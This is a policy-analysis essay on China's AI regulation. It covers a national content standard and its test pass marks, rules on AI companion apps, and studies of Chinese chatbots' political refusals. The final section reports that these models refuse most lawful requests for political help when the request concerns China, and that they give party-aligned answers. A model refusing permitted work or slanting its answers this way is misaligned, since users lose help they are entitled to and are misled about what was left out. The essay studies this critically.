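Sheehan and Singer call control over politically sensitive content "the core driver of China's binding AI regulations to date". Privacy, discrimination and effects on work have been secondary concerns. They think this priority is unlikely to change. But they suggest that Beijing may be starting to take newer concerns about weapons and loss of control seriously, and they don't regard those concerns as a pretence.

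A stronger form of the criticism is that some of the framework's terms are too open-ended to test. A company accused of running a discriminatory hiring tool can check whether the tool treats women worse than men. It has no similar test for "ideological security", and it can't defend a chatbot's case against one-party rule by showing that every sentence was accurate. Dissent becomes a product fault that engineers are expected to fix. But this criticism has force only if the rules that do bind companies use similar terms.

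### The case for risk management

The case for reading the framework as risk management is strongest on deception and dependence. A contractor that uses two thousand fake accounts to discuss a harbour deal deceives the port city's residents, whatever the politics of the deal. Democratic governments also have these concerns. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency warns in *Guided Intelligence* that Europeans could absorb Chinese government narratives from chatbots without knowing that the chatbots run on a Chinese model. California has a law on companion chatbots, signed in October 2025.

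A close comparison from industry is Google DeepMind, which announced a threshold for "harmful manipulation" in its own safety rules one week after version 2.0 came out (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" over the course of interactions in high-stakes situations, where severe harm could reasonably be expected. Before releasing a model that reaches such a threshold, the company reviews a detailed case that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level.

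This threshold concerns a model's power to change beliefs and behaviour, whatever doctrine is at stake. A model that could talk thousands of people out of their savings might reach it, but a chatbot that made one good argument against one-party rule would not. "Ideological security", by contrast, concerns the subject of the answer. DeepMind's example therefore supports the entry on cognitive warfare much better than it supports the mention of ideological security.

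Even the cognitive warfare entry has only partial support. People who read the harbour posts never interact with the model that generated them, so DeepMind's wording may not cover this case. DeepMind is also a company setting rules for its own products, while the CAC can order other companies' products off the market.

### What the standard on generative AI forbids

The most detailed tests for Chinese chatbots are in *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommended one, but it supports the CAC's filing process, which services that can shape public opinion must complete before launch (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). Companies that want to launch a chatbot therefore have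 good reason to follow it, although CSET's translators doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

In CSET's translation, the standard lists 31 risks in training data and answers. The first eight are types of content that violate "socialist core values", the party's official set of values such as patriotism and harmony. The others cover discrimination (nine), commercial violations (five), violations of other people's rights (seven) and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine (two).

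The core values group includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which many countries restrict, but also incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the "national image". Even an accurate report on a poisoned river could harm the national image. The standard has no entries for information cocoons or cognitive warfare, and its main provision on dependence lets parents limit how long children use a service. Its tests therefore cover content and ideology much more fully than cognition.

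| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not fixed | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data | 4,000 items by hand and 10% of the data by software, for each type such as text or images | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% free of all 31 risks |
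| Questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The company draws the questions for the third test from its own bank of at least 2,000. The bank must have at least 50 questions for each risk to core values and each type of discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other risks. Political risks therefore get more questions, but not a stricter pass mark. If a bank of 2,000 had the minimum 400 questions on core values, a model could fail half of those and still reach 90%, as long as all its other answers were acceptable.

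Regulators seem to care more about politics than this arithmetic suggests. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment finding that specialised CAC teams audited models, focusing heavily on politically sensitive questions. This finding is better evidence for the critical reading than the order of the list.

### One question through the tests

Suppose a student asks a chatbot, "Would China be better governed if several parties competed for power?"

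The tests begin long before a user types a prompt, when developers choose training data. A developer considering a foreign political magazine must first sample its website. If reviewers judge that more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the developer must exclude the whole site, including harmless material such as film reviews. Reviewers might reach that judgment because they read essays on multiparty elections as incitement to subvert state power. If the site passes, filters still remove individual essays. The standard recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each risk to core values.

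The developer must then decide whether the model should answer such questions. Under the standard, companies should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and answer all others. The standard lists China's political system among the subjects a general chatbot should not refuse to discuss. The student's question is calm and sincere, so the model should probably answer it. A refusal would count towards the 5% limit, which allows 15 refusals in a sample of 300.

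If a model answers that competition between parties would improve government, a reviewer could mark the answer as a violation of core values. The safest reply describes the present system and gives the official reasons for it. The standard discourages refusals as well as dissent, so it does more than block prohibited content. But this does little to answer the criticism that it is political control, because a student may not notice that a fluent official answer leaves something out, whereas a refusal would at least show that something was missing.

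If a user keeps asking and the company's filters class more than a set number of her questions as illegal or unhealthy, the company must take measures such as suspending her service. The standard doesn't say where criticism ends and incitement begins, so the company has to guess what the regulator would think.

### Rules that came before the framework

The framework had little influence on this standard. The phrase "core socialist values" was already in Article 1 of China's 2022 rules on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and other synthetic media). The rules on generative AI that took effect on 15 August 2023 require services to uphold those values, and Pan and Xu quote bans on subversion, separatism and harm to the nation's image that closely match the standard's first group. TC260 published a technical document on how to test for such content in February 2024, and a draft of the national standard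 followed in May. Version 1.0 of the framework came out that September.

The final standard came after version 1.0, but it treats political content as the older rules do. "Ideological security" in the framework therefore seems to reflect existing policy more than create new policy. This supports Sheehan and Singer's account of China's binding rules. It also weakens any claim that the state needed the framework to treat dissent as a safety failure, because it could already do so.

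### Rules on human-like AI

The best support for reading the framework as risk management is a set of rules on AI companions. The CAC and four other government bodies issued the rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction.

*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the duties of providers. They must not induce emotional dependence or design a service to replace real social contact. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and show a pop-up reminding users that they are talking to an AI if they seem dependent. They must also let users leave easily, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user's life appears to be in danger. Minors may not have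 virtual partners or virtual family members.

These duties would help the widower with the companion app more than the framework's advice against overuse would. The rules require his app to interrupt long sessions with a pop-up and forbid it from arguing when he wants to log off. But he can still dismiss the pop-up, and the rules can't make him contact his friends.

Companies reacted before the rules took effect. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen withdrew user-created agents, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) adds a third service, Yuanbao. The ordinary fines are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), but officials can also order a provider to stop the service.

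The framework may have helped bring these rules about, but it was probably not their origin. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) points out that version 2.0 named dependence on human-like AI as a risk, and that the draft rules, published about three months later, act on that concern. It also gives other causes. China had long restricted children's gaming, and its policy experts often cited the American case of a teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot.

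Singer and Sheehan describe the draft as moving well beyond the early focus on content controls. This qualifies their view from four months earlier but doesn't overturn it, since a government can add new concerns and still put content control first. The California law imposes similar duties, including a reminder after three hours, but it relies on users suing companies to enforce them, whereas China relies on the CAC.

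The Chinese rules still include political control. The article that forbids inducing dependence also bans content that incites subversion, promotes "historical nihilism" or violates socialist core values. A widower's AI companion must not exploit his loneliness, but it also must not agree with him if his memory of a famine contradicts the party's account. The provider has to meet both duties, even though the second protects the party rather than the widower.

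The rules also leave out services for learning, office work and answering factual questions, unless these involve continuing emotional interaction. The rules therefore don't protect a student who has a chatbot write every essay, although version 2.0 lists the loss of independent learning as a risk.

### What Chinese models refuse

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026) shows how politics affects the models themselves. Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity. Some were about expressing an opinion and others about organising people, either for or against the government. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the city names and the word for the government.

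Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1% of English requests about China, but only 24.0% of the same requests about a foreign country. For example, Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition in Chinese cities. General caution can't explain this gap, because the activity was identical. Four American models also refused more often when the request was about China, but the gap was smaller. They refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign country.

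The Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government and 41.7% of requests to criticise it. They therefore don't seem to be simply suppressing dissent. They seem more sensitive to collective action than to criticism, which matches earlier research on censorship of Chinese social media. Even so, 41.7% is a high refusal rate for lawful criticism under a standard that requires companies to answer everything not obviously extreme or illegal. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies may refuse too much because a forbidden answer does them more harm than a needless refusal, but their experiment can't separate this from the effects of training data or ordinary safety training.

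The gap in refusals between China and foreign countries was about 42 percentage points smaller when the researchers asked in Chinese. Part of the difference arose because the models dodged the request without openly refusing in 23% of Chinese answers, compared with 2% of English ones. Counting refusals also misses slanted answers. NIST found that another Kimi model, K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.

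These studies measure how models behave, not the effect of the framework. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Pan and Xu, who compared nine models on 145 political questions, claim that Chinese regulation caused the refusals. The framework could not have caused the refusals Pan and Xu recorded for two Chinese models from 2023, BaiChuan and Ernie Bot, which refused about 60% and 32% of the questions in Chinese a year before TC260 published version 1.0.
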